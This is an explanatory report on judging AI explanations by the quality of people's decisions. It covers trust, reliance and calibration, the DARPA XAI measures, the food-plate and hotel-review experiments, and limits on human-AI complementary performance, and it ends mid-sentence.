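# Task performance as a test of whether AI explanations help people

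## Explanations, trust and reliance when people decide with AI advice

Many AI systems give advice to a person who then makes the decision. In this setting, an explanation is information shown next to the advice about why the system gave it or why it is right. The field that builds and studies such explanations is called explainable AI, or XAI. The most direct test of whether an explanation helps people is task performance, which is the quality of their final decisions, scored against the correct answers or by their consequences. If people decide better with the explanation than without it, it has helped them.

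In a typical case from radiology, a 63-year-old man comes to an emergency department with a cough, and a physician reads his chest X-ray. An AI system suggests pneumonia in the upper lobe of the right lung and draws a box around the suspicious area. The physician considers this output along with the X-ray and decides on a diagnosis. Prinster, Mahmood and Saria (2024), in *Care to Explain?*, used this patient in an experiment, and Healthcare in Europe's *Too much trust in AI?* reprinted the images. AuntMinnie's *Radiologists prefer local AI advice over global* reports that 220 radiologists and internal or emergency physicians each read eight such X-rays with suggestions from a simulated AI assistant. This arrangement resembles ordinary practice. *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays* points out that the output of radiology software that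 does not diagnose on its own amounts to advice, which a physician can accept or reject.

### Kinds of explanation

The box is a feature highlight, an explanation that marks the parts of the input that most influenced the output. On images, highlights are usually boxes or coloured heat maps. In the X-ray experiment, the boxes were tighter when the AI's stated confidence was high (80 to 94 percent) and looser when it was low (65 to 79 percent), so a careful reader could have got a hint about reliability from the box alone. It is easy to read too much into highlights. In slides from 2019 (*Conceptual Model and Measurement Issues for Explainable AI*), the psychologist Robert Hoffman listed among his concerns the belief that such pictures reveal what a machine "pays attention to".

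Other physicians in the experiment saw examples of earlier X-rays that resembled the current one. Rutgers University and GE Healthcare built a comparable tool for pneumothorax, a buildup of air between the lung and the chest wall. The tool shows the patient's image beside examples with and without the condition, and an algorithm picks the examples that should best teach the user why the classifier made its decision.

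Prinster and colleagues call highlights "local" explanations and similar images "global" ones, but usage varies. *Examining the effect of explanation on satisfaction and trust* defines a local explanation as one that justifies a particular diagnosis and a global explanation as one that describes how the system diagnoses in general. By that definition, images chosen for one patient could well count as local. Readers comparing studies therefore have to check what participants saw instead of relying on the label.

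A counterfactual explanation describes what would have changed the output, for example that the suggestion would have been "normal" if the upper lobe had been clear. In *DARPA’s Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program*, Gunning and Aha describe a Charles River Analytics system that finds such dependencies. It adds or removes concepts that a user would recognise, records how the output changes, and builds a causal model from the results. A written rationale gives the reasons in a sentence, such as "this object is a bicycle because it has two wheels and handlebars", an example from another team in the same programme.

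Current language models also produce a reasoning trace, the intermediate text that a model generates before its answer. Traces can be very long, and participants in the study behind *ReTrace* (2025), a tool that turns traces into diagrams, found it demanding to check an answer against the plain text. Many users therefore see a summary, which is a different text from the trace. For *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge* (2025), the researchers judged the full reasoning of a Gemini model too long to show. They prompted a model to condense it into three reasons, written in the first person as if the writer were still working through the problem, and they also made a one-paragraph version. Participants thus read a rewritten text with a persuasive form. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) tests traces and summaries separately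 by showing each participant only one of five displays, which include a trace and a summary.

### Trust, reliance and understanding

The standard definition of trust in this literature comes from *Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a review of research on how people work with automated equipment. The review defines trust as "the attitude that an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" when the situation is uncertain and the individual stands to lose something. Beliefs about the machine influence this attitude, the attitude influences the person's intention, and the intention leads to behaviour if circumstances allow. Reliance is the resulting behaviour, which for AI advice means whether the person follows it.

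The third thing is understanding, which can be of the task or of the AI. A physician who understands the task knows, for instance, what pneumonia looks like on a film and what can imitate it. Understanding the AI includes knowing how it arrives at a suggestion and on which films it tends to fail. Psychologists call a person's understanding of a system a mental model.

*Trust and Reliance in XAI* (2022) argues for measuring trust with questionnaires, because it is an attitude, and reliance by what people do, such as how far they shift an estimate towards the advice. One measure can't simply replace the other, and *Trust, distrust, and appropriate reliance in (X)AI* (2023) lists several studies in which trust and reliance diverged. Records of everyday chatbot use are not enough to measure either one. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) observes that they contain what users typed next but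 leave users' private beliefs and later decisions largely unobserved.

Trust, reliance and understanding can each move while the others stay put:

- An operator may trust a machine and intend to use it, yet have no time to switch it on, or find that switching it on costs more effort than it saves. Lee and See use this case to show why trust does not fix reliance.
- A person may have to rely on a system without trusting it much, a possibility that Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, mention in their review of 22 experiments. A physician alone on a night shift might be in that position.
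- A physician who learns that the AI often misreads films from portable bedside machines understands it better and, with good reason, trusts it less on those films.
- Radiologists who used the pneumothorax tool could predict the algorithm's output better than they could predict the condition itself, as Turek, in *Explainable AI (XAI)*, reports. They had learned about the AI without learning as much about the disease. Guessing the AI's output is a proxy task, a substitute for the real decision, and success at it need not carry over.

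The X-ray experiment contains another example of behaviour and ratings separating. The researchers measured "simple trust", which Applied Radiology's *Study Says Incorrect AI Advice Influences Diagnostic Decisions* describes as how quickly a physician agreed or disagreed with the advice. That is closer to what this report calls reliance. Physicians showed more simple trust when the explanation used highlights than when it used similar images, whether or not the advice was correct. Yet there was no evidence that the type of explanation changed how useful they rated the AI or how confident they felt in their diagnoses. The result on simple trust only just passed the usual threshold for statistical significance (adjusted p = .048), so it is better evidence that behaviour and ratings can differ than of how much they differ.

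Some researchers state separate hypotheses about understanding, trust and reliance. *The Impact of Expectation Management and Model Transparency on Radiologists' Trust*, a study of radiologists assessing lung nodules, makes one prediction about the radiologists' mental model, another about their trust and a third about how often they use the AI's recommendations.

### When trust is appropriate

People can trust a machine too much or too little. Lee and See open with the cruise ship Royal Majesty, whose navigation system malfunctioned and whose crew let it drift off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. They compare this with paper mill operators who rejected automatic controllers and lost their benefits. Following earlier work, they call the first failure misuse and the second disuse. Trust should match the machine's real capability, and they describe this match in three ways.

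*Calibration* is how well a person's trust in a machine matches its capability. Overtrust is trust that exceeds capability, and distrust is trust that falls short of it. *Resolution* is how finely trust follows differences in capability. It is poor when a large change in capability produces only a small change in trust. *Specificity* is how closely trust is tied to a particular part of the machine or a particular time. With high functional specificity, a physician trusts the AI's pneumonia suggestions and its fracture suggestions to different degrees. With high temporal specificity, trust drops when conditions worsen, such as when a new scanner produces images the AI handles badly.

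A made-up example shows why calibration alone is not enough. Suppose the AI is right on 95 percent of standard films and 50 percent of bedside films, and two-thirds of the films are standard. It is then right 80 percent of the time overall. A physician who puts the chance of a correct suggestion at 80 percent for every film is perfectly calibrated on average, but overtrusts the AI by 30 points on bedside films and undertrusts it by 15 points on standard films. Calibrated trust can therefore mean trust that matches the AI's average reliability (overall calibration) or trust that matches its reliability case by case. An explanation shown with each film is mostly meant to achieve the second, because a single sentence about the AI's track record could achieve the first.

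Lee and See also sort the information that trust can rest on into three kinds: performance (what the machine does and how reliably), process (how it works) and purpose (why its designers built it). Most explanations of single outputs give process information, and the user still has to infer from it whether the output is likely to be right.

People's general readiness to trust machines is a poor predictor of whether they will misuse them. Lee and See cite a 1993 experiment in which, when the automation's reliability stayed constant, people who scored high on a scale of complacency towards automation caught 53.4 percent of its failures, while low scorers caught 18.7 percent. They suggest that trusting people may be better at adjusting their trust to the machine, but say this needs study.

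*Measures for explainable AI* (2023) objects that the calibration account treats trust as one state that settles towards one ideal value. It argues that real users hold a mixture of justified and unjustified trust and mistrust, which varies with the task and the situation. The objection applies most strongly to experiments that measure trust with a single score at the end. Lee and See's notion of specificity already allows for much of the variation.

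### The Hoffman measures and the DARPA programme

That paper revises proposals that Hoffman, Shane Mueller, Gary Klein and Jordan Litman made in *Metrics for Explainable AI* (2018). The four researchers wanted a separate instrument for each thing an explanation might change.

| Measure | Who provides the data | What it records |
|---|---|---|
| Goodness checklist | Researchers who did not build the system | Yes or no answers on whether the explanation is, for example, detailed, complete and actionable |
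| Satisfaction scale | Users, after working with the system | Five-point agreement with very similar statements |
| Mental-model tasks | Users, during or after the work | Predictions of the AI's output, explanations in the user's own words, diagrams, errors spotted in a flawed explanation |
| Curiosity checklist | Users, when they ask for an explanation | Why they asked, for instance because the output surprised them |
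| Trust scale | Users, ideally more than once | Agreement with eight statements about confidence, predictability, reliability, wariness and the like |
| Performance measures | The work itself | Success at the main task, speed, correct predictions of the AI, ease of correcting it |

The 2018 paper tested the satisfaction scale most. Its items had good internal consistency (Cronbach's alpha was 0.86). Deliberately good explanations got a mean score of 42.75 from eight volunteers, and deliberately bad ones got 30.00. The gap was large but, with so few raters, only marginally significant. Even a sound satisfaction scale measures a feeling, and the paper warns that people may report satisfaction when their understanding is piecemeal or wrong. The trust scale is also limited, because one item asks users whether they agree that they can count on the tool "to be correct all the time". If the AI sometimes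 errs, full agreement is a sign of overtrust.

Hoffman's group did this work for DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense. DARPA's 2016 call for proposals, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, described measuring the effectiveness of explanations as "a research challenge in its own right". The programme began in May 2017 with eleven teams to build systems and one, which included Hoffman's group, to supply the psychology. Gunning and Aha described how the programme's measurements fit together. In their model, the user receives a recommendation and an explanation, and evaluators can test the explanation for goodness and satisfaction. The explanation revises the user's mental model, which evaluators can test for accuracy. A better mental model should improve task performance, and the whole experience should lead to appropriate trust, so that the user knows when to follow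 the system and when not to. The plan for the first evaluations included conditions with full, partial and no explanations.

Every step in that chain is a hypothesis. Hoffman and his co-authors call their own version of the diagram deficient as a psychological theory, and they cite research from 1988 in which people controlled a simulated industrial process well despite a limited and even incorrect understanding of it. So good performance does not prove that a user has a good mental model, and an explanation may satisfy users without changing their performance or their mental model. User studies in the programme involved about 12,700 participants. Summarizing the lessons, Turek reports that users prefer AI systems that explain their decisions, but that gains in task performance depend on how difficult the task is.

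### Right and wrong advice, accepted and rejected

Knowing whether the physician followed the advice is of little use without knowing whether the advice was right. Crossing the two gives four cases.

| | The person accepts the advice | The person rejects the advice |
|---|---|---|
| **The AI is right** | Appropriate acceptance: the AI suggests pneumonia, the patient has it, and the physician reports it | Underreliance: the patient has pneumonia, but the physician overrules the AI |
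| **The AI is wrong** | Overreliance: the patient does not have pneumonia, but the physician reports it on the AI's suggestion | Appropriate rejection: the physician sees that the suggestion is mistaken and sets it aside |

Overreliance is following advice that the person should have rejected, and underreliance is rejecting advice that the person should have followed. Raees and Papangelis use the terms in the same way, and add that a person who accepts every suggestion from a highly accurate system will score well without relying on it appropriately, because they are only complying.

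An explanation can shift people between these cells in two ways. It may change their acceptance tendency, which is how readily they accept the AI's advice whether or not it is correct. If acceptance tendency rises, people move from the right-hand column to the left in both rows, so underreliance falls and overreliance grows. The explanation may also improve discrimination, the ability to tell when the AI is right and when it is wrong. Better discrimination moves people left in the top row and right in the bottom row. It also makes complementary performance possible, in which the person and the AI together do better than either alone.

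Real decisions do not always fit the cells. Physicians in the X-ray experiment could modify a suggestion as well as accept or reject it. A physician who agrees with the AI may have reached the same diagnosis before seeing the suggestion, in which case the agreement is not reliance. A physician who correctly rejects a false pneumonia diagnosis may still replace it with another wrong one, so researchers need to score the final decision as well as the response to the advice.

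## Why explanations are judged by the decisions people make with them

Researchers can judge an explanation by many things besides the final decision. *Explainability in Focus* (Stumpf, Teso and Daly, 2025) reports on a seminar at Schloss Dagstuhl, a German centre for computer science meetings. Timo Speith presented a review of 160 publications in which he had found nearly 250 properties proposed for evaluating explainable AI. Many of these overlapped or were the same property under different names. Stumpf also complained that many studies of explanations never involve people, and Nava Tintarev noted that the field has few replications.

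An older scheme sorts evaluations by how close they come to real use. Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, distinguish three levels:

- *Application-grounded* evaluation puts the intended users to work on the real task. For a diagnostic system, in the example given by *Interpretability and Explainability* (2020), doctors would diagnose with its help and researchers would compare their performance with a reasonable baseline.
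- *Human-grounded* evaluation gives people a simpler task. Typical ones, according to *Explain To Decide* (2023), are choosing between two options, predicting the system's output (forward simulation) and working out what change to the input would change the output (counterfactual simulation).
- *Functionally grounded* evaluation involves no people. A formal property of the explanation, such as its length, stands in for its usefulness.

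Each step down this list saves money and time, but adds an assumption that the result will carry over to real decisions.

### Four yardsticks

| Yardstick | What researchers record | What a high score shows | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fidelity to the model | Whether the features or rules in the explanation really drive the output | The explanation describes the model truthfully | Users may ignore it, misread it or have no use for it |
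| Users' ratings | Answers about satisfaction, trust, helpfulness or perceived understanding | People like the explanation and may be willing to use it | People can like an explanation that leads them to accept errors |
| Predicting the AI's output | How often people guess correctly what the AI will answer | People have learned something about the AI's behaviour | The task makes people study the explanation, which they may not do at work |
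| Quality of final decisions | Whether decisions are correct, or what follows from them | People decided better with the explanation | The gain may come from deferring to an accurate AI |

Fidelity has the most direct test, in which researchers change whatever the explanation marks as important and see whether the output changes. If they blank out the boxed area of an X-ray and the AI still suggests pneumonia, the box didn't mark what mattered. Stumpf and colleagues want researchers to run this check before any user study, along with a check that similar inputs get similar explanations. That order makes sense, but neither check measures how the explanation affects the user.

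The technical merit of an explanation method does not always predict whether it helps people make better decisions. *Are model explanations useful in practice?* (Chen and Talwalkar, 2023) describes a study in which fraud analysts judged real online purchases. The analysts saw a model's fraud score, either alone or with an explanation from LIME, SHAP or Tree Interpreter, three popular methods that estimate how much each feature contributed to the score. None of the three improved their decisions. In a second project, people matched documents, a simplified version of assigning reviewers to scientific papers. Highlights showing which passages of the two documents resembled each other improved their choices, although the highlights did not explain the model.

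The matching project also shows that ratings can be misleading. Most participants who saw highlights from popular explanation methods believed that the highlights helped, yet they made worse decisions than participants who saw only the model's score. *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI* (Buçinca, Lin and colleagues, 2020) collects similar cases from earlier work. In one of these, a study by Lakkaraju and Bastani, participants trusted a biased model almost ten times more when a misleading explanation hid the bias than when a truthful one revealed it.

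Ratings are sometimes useful. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence Evaluating the Objective and Subjective Impacts of xAI* (2022) compared several explanation methods in a user study and found that a composite scale of transparency, usability and simulatability (how predictable the system seems) correlated with both performance and trust. The researchers derived the scale after the fact from their own survey data, so it would need to be tested on new participants before it could replace a performance measure.

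### The plates-of-food experiments

Buçinca and colleagues tested ratings and prediction tasks against real decisions, using nearly the same materials for both. Participants saw 24 photographs of plates of food, and the question for each was whether fat made up at least a certain percentage of the nutrients. A simulated AI got 18 plates right and six wrong, and gave two kinds of explanation. Inductive explanations showed four other plates that the AI treated as similar and left participants to draw the conclusion. Deductive explanations listed the ingredients the AI had recognised. An attentive person could spot errors in either kind. The AI mistook churros with chocolate for sweet potato fries with barbecue sauce on one plate, and apples and beets for avocados and bacon on another. Everyone who saw explanations got one kind for 12 plates and the other kind for the other 12.

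In the first experiment, 183 online workers did a proxy task. The researchers told them the true fat content and asked what the AI would decide. In the second, 102 other workers made the real decision and judged the fat content themselves. Of these, 18 had no AI, 19 saw the AI's recommendation without an explanation, and 65 saw recommendations with explanations.

| | Similar plates (inductive) | Ingredient lists (deductive) |
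|---|---|---|
| Proxy task: correct predictions of the AI | 64% | 64% |
| Proxy task: trust, from 1 to 5 | 3.55 | 3.40 |
| Proxy task: share who preferred this AI | 62% | 38% |
| Real task: trust, from 1 to 5 | 3.44 | 3.68 |
| Real task: share who preferred this AI | 37% | 63% |
| Real task: correct answers when the AI was right | 78% | 81% |
| Real task: correct answers when the AI was wrong | 63% | 48% |

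People who did the proxy task trusted and preferred the AI that showed similar plates. People who made real decisions trusted and preferred the AI that listed ingredients, and 68 percent of them found it the more helpful of the two. But when the AI was wrong, they were 15 points less accurate with the ingredient lists they preferred than with the similar plates (p = .01). When the AI was right, they were slightly more accurate with the ingredient lists, but the difference was not significant. Accuracy on the proxy task did not reveal this problem, because participants predicted the AI's answers about equally well with both kinds of explanation, even on the plates where the explanation was faulty (40 and 41 percent). The researchers repeated both experiments with almost the same set-up and got the same main results.

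Explanations improved participants' accuracy. Participants without any AI answered 46 percent of the questions correctly, about what guessing would achieve on yes-or-no questions. Accuracy was 68 percent with the AI's recommendations alone and 74 percent with explanations added (p = .02 for the difference). Overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the two kinds of explanation. The AI was right on three-quarters of the plates, so the figures in the table average out to roughly 74 percent for similar plates and 73 percent for ingredient lists. Reporting only average accuracy would therefore have hidden the difference between them, even though task performance is the right measure.

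Buçinca and colleagues attribute the reversal to the effort each task required. The proxy task required participants to study the explanation, and they favoured the kind that took less thought. In the real task, they could skip the explanation and accept the AI's recommendation. The researchers suspect that many did so when shown the ingredient lists, and that the lists may also have made the AI look more competent.

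A third study gave this account some indirect support. Eleven people, mostly graduate students, made the real decisions in a laboratory while saying their thoughts aloud. Eight preferred the similar plates and ten found them easier to understand, as in the proxy task. The researchers suggest that thinking aloud, a standard method for observing users, changed people's behaviour by making them think harder about the explanations. But the group was tiny and differed in education from the online workers, which could also explain the result. Many participants said that errors were easier to spot with the similar plates, but they agreed with the AI's wrong recommendations more often when shown them, the opposite of what happened in the online experiment.

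The experiments show that ratings and proxy tasks can fail, but not how often. They compare only two explanation designs, with one simulated AI and one topic. The proxy task also differed from the real one in more than the question asked, since only its participants knew the true fat content. Those participants gave higher ratings to the design that later helped people catch errors, so a team relying on their ratings would have chosen well by luck.

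### The argument for task performance

The case for judging explanations by decisions does not depend on this one set of experiments. It runs as follows:

1. Someone shows an explanation with AI advice in order to improve people's decisions.
2. An evaluation, as Doshi-Velez and Kim put it, "should match the claimed contribution". Here the claimed contribution is better decisions.
3. An explanation can improve decisions only by changing some of them. It can reduce underreliance or overreliance, or lead the person to a better answer that differs from both their own first idea and the AI's.
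4. Better understanding and better-calibrated trust should both produce such changes. A physician who has understood that the AI misreads bedside films will overrule more of its false alarms on them. So will a physician whose trust simply drops when a bedside film comes up.
5. If decisions are no better over a fair range of cases, the explanation has not done what it was there to do, however faithful or popular it is.

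The fourth step needs the most care because understanding can improve decisions only if the task leaves room for improvement and the explanation contains something the person can use. Researchers can work out both conditions formally before they recruit anyone. A physician who already reads every film correctly cannot improve with an explanation, and a small experiment can miss a real improvement. A null result therefore counts against an explanation only when the experiment could have detected a benefit.

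The argument also does not work in reverse, because good decisions do not prove good understanding. In the food experiment, a person who copied every recommendation without reading the explanations would have scored 75 percent, slightly more than the participants who had explanations. Identifying the source of a gain requires further measurements, including separate tests of what users understood.

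### Objections

Rosenfeld (2021), in *Better Metrics for Evaluating Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, would rather measure the explanation itself. He argues that researchers can build user studies that confirm what they already believe, and that many explanations come from a second, simpler model whose logic differs from that of the AI. If users do well with such an explanation, it is unclear what the study has validated. He proposes four metrics:

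- D is the difference in performance between the opaque model and the best transparent one. If the first is 99.5 percent accurate and the second 95.5 percent, the opaque model buys four points of accuracy at the price of transparency.
- R is the number of rules in the explanation. Each rule beyond a chosen number costs a penalty, so with one free rule and a penalty of 0.005, an explanation with five rules loses 0.02 from its performance score.
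- F is the number of input features that the explanation uses, with a similar penalty.
- S is stability, or how similar the explanations stay when the data change slightly.

These metrics take little work to compute, and a researcher cannot influence them by picking a flattering task. But somebody has to decide how large the penalty for a fifth rule should be, and Rosenfeld himself suggests user studies for setting the penalties. He also accepts that where the goal is a better joint decision, the evaluation should take account of the joint performance of person and AI. As a reason to doubt that explanations help, he cites an experiment with 3,800 participants in which more detailed explanations hurt performance. That result supports the case for user studies, since counting rules could at most have hinted at it. His worry about confirmation bias is sound, but the remedy is better experiments,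 with fair comparison groups and hypotheses fixed in advance.

A more practical difficulty is that user studies take up participants' time. The fraud analysts in the study that Chen and Talwalkar describe had to take time off from their regular work. They therefore propose screening explanations first with a machine-learning model, which receives everything a participant would see, including the explanation, and learns to predict the correct answer. If the model does no better with the explanation than without it, the explanation probably adds little information about the answer. For the fraud task, the screening agreed with the negative result of the user study. Screening can help researchers choose which explanations to test on people, but it cannot replace those tests because it does not imitate human judgement.

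*Why is plausibility surprisingly problematic as an XAI criterion?* (Jin, Li and Hamarneh, 2023) criticizes another measure, plausibility, which is how closely an AI's explanation resembles the one a human would give. For example, it might be measured by how far the area the AI highlights overlaps with the area a radiologist would mark. In a review of papers from 2014 to 2020 that proposed new explanation methods, 62 of the 181 with a quantitative evaluation relied on plausibility. But an explanation can look convincing even when the AI's advice is wrong. If an AI is right 90 percent of the time, and more plausible explanations raise doctors' acceptance of its advice by five percentage points regardless of whether it is correct, doctors will accept wrong advice in another 0.5 percent of cases.

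Their mathematical results show why this cannot lead to complementary performance. Let *h* be the accuracy of the person alone and *m* that of the AI alone. Let *a* be the share of right advice that the person accepts and *b* the share of wrong advice. If a person who rejects the advice is right at the usual rate *h*, the accuracy of the two together is

*t* = *h* + *m*(1 − *h*)*a* − *h*(1 − *m*)*b*.

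The second term counts the cases in which good advice replaces a human error, and the third counts those in which bad advice replaces a correct human answer. When *a* and *b* are equal, the formula simplifies to *h* + *a*(*m* − *h*), which always lies between the accuracy of the person and that of the AI. Suppose a physician is right 70 percent of the time and an AI is right 80 percent of the time. If the physician accepts 90 percent of both good and bad advice, their combined accuracy is 79 percent. If the physician accepts 90 percent of the good advice but only 40 percent of the bad, it is 86 percent. These figures assume that the physician's errors are independent of the AI's, but in practice the physician may well misread the same films as the AI.

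Jin and colleagues conclude that plausibility is useful only as a means, when it is high for right advice and low for wrong advice. This fits the argument for task performance, but they also require every explanation method to pass a basic test of faithfulness first. They are right to require this of explanations that claim to show how the AI reached its advice. An explanation used for decision support doesn't have to be faithful unless it makes that claim, because it can instead show why the advice is correct. The document highlights that helped people match papers, for example, did not describe what the model did.

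The most recent criticism concerns complementary performance, in which a person and an AI do better together than either does alone. Many researchers treat this as the standard that a person working with an AI should meet. Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026), in *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, argue that it is evidence that a way of working is reliable and should not serve as a measure on its own. If the AI never errs, a person who follows it will decide well but cannot outperform it. An unskilled person and a poor AI can meet the standard by doing less badly together than apart. An average can also hide worse results for one group of patients. And researchers can compute the measure only once they know the correct answers, so a physician cannot use it to decide what to do about the scan they are reading.

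Their other complaint is that the standard ignores costs. They imagine a forensic laboratory where an examiner and a voice-recognition tool usually agree. Working through a case together makes the result slightly more accurate, but it takes scarce hours and delays trials. They propose subtracting the cost from the gain:

net gain = Δ − *λc*,

where Δ is the reduction in error compared with the better of the two working alone, *c* is the cost of working together, and *λ* is the improvement that the institution demands per unit of cost. If a laboratory demands 0.2 percentage points per extra minute, ten extra minutes per case have to lower the error rate by more than two points.

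Most of this does not undermine the test of an explanation, which only compares people who have the explanation with people who have the same advice without it. In the food experiment, the explanations raised accuracy from 68 to 74 percent, a clear gain, although the AI alone would have scored 75. The points about time and hidden groups still apply. An explanation that adds two percentage points of accuracy but doubles the reading time may not be worth showing, so a good experiment records both accuracy and reading time.

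### Purposes other than decision support

The argument applies when a person has to make a decision and wants to make it well. People also use explanations for other purposes, for which the accuracy of decisions made with AI advice is often the wrong measure.

In debugging, a developer or medical expert uses explanations to find out why a model fails and correct it. Stumpf and colleagues sketch an experiment in which experts look at 20 images of tumours, about three of them misclassified, and correct the model's output. The researchers then retrain the model on the corrections and test it on new images. The main score is how much the model improves, compared with how much it improves when experts work without explanations.

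An auditor wants to know whether a system is fair or safe, and does not accept or reject its advice case by case. Stumpf and colleagues therefore consider joint performance and reliance irrelevant to audits. They instead list fidelity, stability, the auditor's actual understanding, the range of cases the explanations cover, and the auditor's self-reported trust. Fidelity belongs on the list because an explanation that misdescribes the model can hide the bias the auditor is looking for. Self-reported trust is a weaker choice because a misleading explanation easily raised it in Lakkaraju and Bastani's study. Researchers could also score the audit itself by planting a known bias in some systems and counting how many auditors find it and how many report a bias where there is none.

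A rejected job applicant has to decide whether to contest the decision, not whether to follow advice. A counterfactual explanation might show the applicant that one more year of experience would have changed the outcome, or that the system had misread the CV. A suitable test would measure whether applicants with explanations find real errors more often and leave sound decisions alone. For some decisions, the correct answer never becomes known. A bank that refuses a loan does not learn whether the applicant would have repaid it, so researchers would need invented cases with known errors.

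Rosenfeld describes a company whose AI finds 99.5 percent of cancers while radiologists find 97 percent, and asks whether the radiologists would learn to find cancer better if the system explained its logic. Their accuracy while using the AI would not show this, because a radiologist who copied every suggestion would score 99.5 percent and learn nothing. The researchers would have to test the radiologists on new films without the AI.

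## Choosing a task on which an explanation could help

An explanation can help only where people's decisions can be improved, so researchers should check the task before they recruit participants for the main experiment. They need to estimate how much better the decisions could be, and then judge whether people could achieve that improvement with the information they are given.

### How overlapping errors limit a person and an AI

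Suppose a physician and an AI each judge whether 100 chest X-rays show pneumonia, yes or no, and each gets 80 right. If their errors are independent, both are wrong on about four X-rays (20 percent of 20). At least one is right on the rest, so a physician who always knew which answer to keep would score about 96 percent. If they err on the same 20 X-rays, no way of choosing between their answers can beat 80 percent.

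Most real cases lie somewhere in between. Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?*, give the share of cases in which both are wrong as

*w* = *ef* + *ρ*√(*e*(1 − *e*)*f*(1 − *f*)),

where *e* is the person's error rate, *f* is the AI's, and *ρ* is the correlation between their errors. The ceiling is 1 − *w*, and on yes-or-no questions the two disagree in *e* + *f* − 2*w* of the cases. With both at 80 percent accuracy, the formulas give these figures:

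| Correlation of errors | Both wrong | They disagree | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.25 (errors never coincide) | 0% | 40% | 100% |
| 0 (independent errors) | 4% | 32% | 96% |
| 0.5 | 12% | 16% | 88% |
| 1 (identical errors) | 20% | 0% | 80% |

More overlap lowers the ceiling and also leaves fewer disagreements to warn the physician that something may be wrong.

A physician who notices a disagreement still doesn't know which answer is right. If the errors are independent, both are right on 64 films and disagree on 32. A physician who tosses a coin for those 32 gets half of them right and ends up at 80 percent again. Guo, Wu and Yiu show that, in general, choosing at random when the two disagree yields only the average of their accuracies. To do better, the physician needs some further clue about which answer to believe, such as how confident each is, or an explanation.

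Their paper also states that a person and an AI of equal accuracy can together outperform either alone only if the correlation of their errors is below roughly that accuracy. Researchers should not use this threshold to rule tasks in or out. According to a footnote, the formula behind it is exact only near chance, and at 80 percent accuracy it gives a threshold of 3.2, which no correlation can reach. The formula for *w* is not restricted to accuracies near chance.

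There is less to gain when one side is much more accurate than the other. Suppose an AI is right 95 percent of the time and a person is right 60 percent of the time. If their errors are independent, both are wrong in 2 percent of cases, so the ceiling is 98 percent, three points above the AI alone. To gain those three points, the person has to find the 3 cases in 100 where they are right and the AI is wrong, among the 41 where the two disagree. Overruling the AI in a random tenth of the disagreements would lower accuracy by about 3.5 points. If the person also makes every error the AI makes, there is nothing to gain.

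These ceilings assume that the final answer is either the person's original answer or the AI's. But an explanation could also lead a physician to reject an answer that both gave. For instance, if both diagnosed pneumonia, the physician might see that the AI's box sits on a skin fold and realize that she had made the same mistake. Guo, Wu and Yiu exclude this kind of reasoning from their theory. The ceiling is therefore a guide to how much a person could gain by relying on the AI selectively, and someone who learns something about the case from an explanation could in principle exceed it.

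### Earlier studies in which the AI alone did best

Many early experiments on explanations used tasks that the AI did far better than people. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2021) collected studies that had reported better decisions with AI explanations and added a comparison with the AI working alone. Where a paper had several experiments, they used one in which people and the AI were most evenly matched. The last column below, calculated from their figures, shows the share of the performance gap between people and the AI that people closed with the AI's help.

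| Task | People alone | AI alone | People with AI | Share of gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deceptive reviews, first study | 51.1% | 87.0% | 74.6% | 65% |
| Deceptive reviews, second study | 54.6% | 86.3% | 74.0% | 61% |
| Income category | 65% | 75% | 73% | 80% |
| Loan defaults (score scaled from 0 to 1) | 0 | 1 | 0.68 | 68% |
| Risk of low blood oxygen (AUC, where 0.5 is chance) | 0.66 | 0.81 | 0.78 | 80% |
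| Fat content of meals | 46% | 75% | 74% | 97% |
| House prices (average error) | $331,000 | $200,000 | $232,000 | 76% |

The row on meals reports the plates-of-food experiment. In every row, people did better with the AI than without it, but would have done better still by copying it. Bansal and colleagues point out that a large gap in accuracy between people and the AI leaves little room for complementary performance, and makes it more likely that people will be wrong on every case the AI gets wrong. For their own experiments, they chose cases on which the AI was about as accurate as people.

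The 74.6 percent in the first row did not involve an explanation. It comes from *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models* (Lai and Tan, 2018), in which online workers decided whether reviews of Chicago hotels were genuine or made up. Each version of the display had 80 workers, who judged 20 reviews each.

| What workers saw with the review | Accuracy |
|---|---|
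| Nothing | 51.1% |
| The AI's answer | 61.9% |
| The AI's answer and two similar reviews | 69.7% |
| The AI's answer and a heat map of the words that mattered most to it | 72.5% |
| The AI's answer and a statement that it is about 87 percent accurate | 74.6% |

One sentence about the AI's track record did at least as well as the best explanation. Simply deferring to the AI could produce this result. A worker who copied the AI on a random two-thirds of the reviews and guessed on the rest would score about 75 percent.

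Two further results make deference the likelier source of much of the gain. When Lai and Tan highlighted words at random, workers still agreed with the AI more often than when they saw its answer alone. Agreement was 73.4 percent with random highlights and 78.7 percent with real ones. Workers also scored higher when told, falsely, that the AI was 50 percent accurate than when given no figure. Deference probably doesn't explain the whole gain, since workers who saw the true accuracy followed correct answers significantly more often than incorrect ones. But a comparison with people working alone cannot separate deference from this selective agreement.

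The same study shows why a high ceiling is not enough to justify a task. People were right 51.1 percent of the time and the AI 87 percent. If their errors were independent, the ceiling would be about 94 percent, seven points above the AI's accuracy. Replacing the people with coin flips would give almost the same ceiling, because a coin is right half the time and its errors are independent of the AI's. But a coin flip carries no information about the review. The calculation counts lucky guesses the same way as knowledge, so researchers need a second limit, based on what someone could infer from the information in the experiment.

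### Measuring the room for improvement

Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, derive such a limit from decision theory. They first specify the decision task, which consists of the possible actions, the possible states of the world, the probability of each state before anyone looks at the case, and a utility function *u*(*a*, *s*) that scores action *a* when the true state is *s*. Their main example is a physician deciding whether to do a biopsy. A biopsy scores 1 if the patient has the disease and 0 if not. Skipping it scores 0.5 either way, a value they chose for demonstration.

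They then compare two scores. The baseline is the best average score that anyone could get by treating every case alike:

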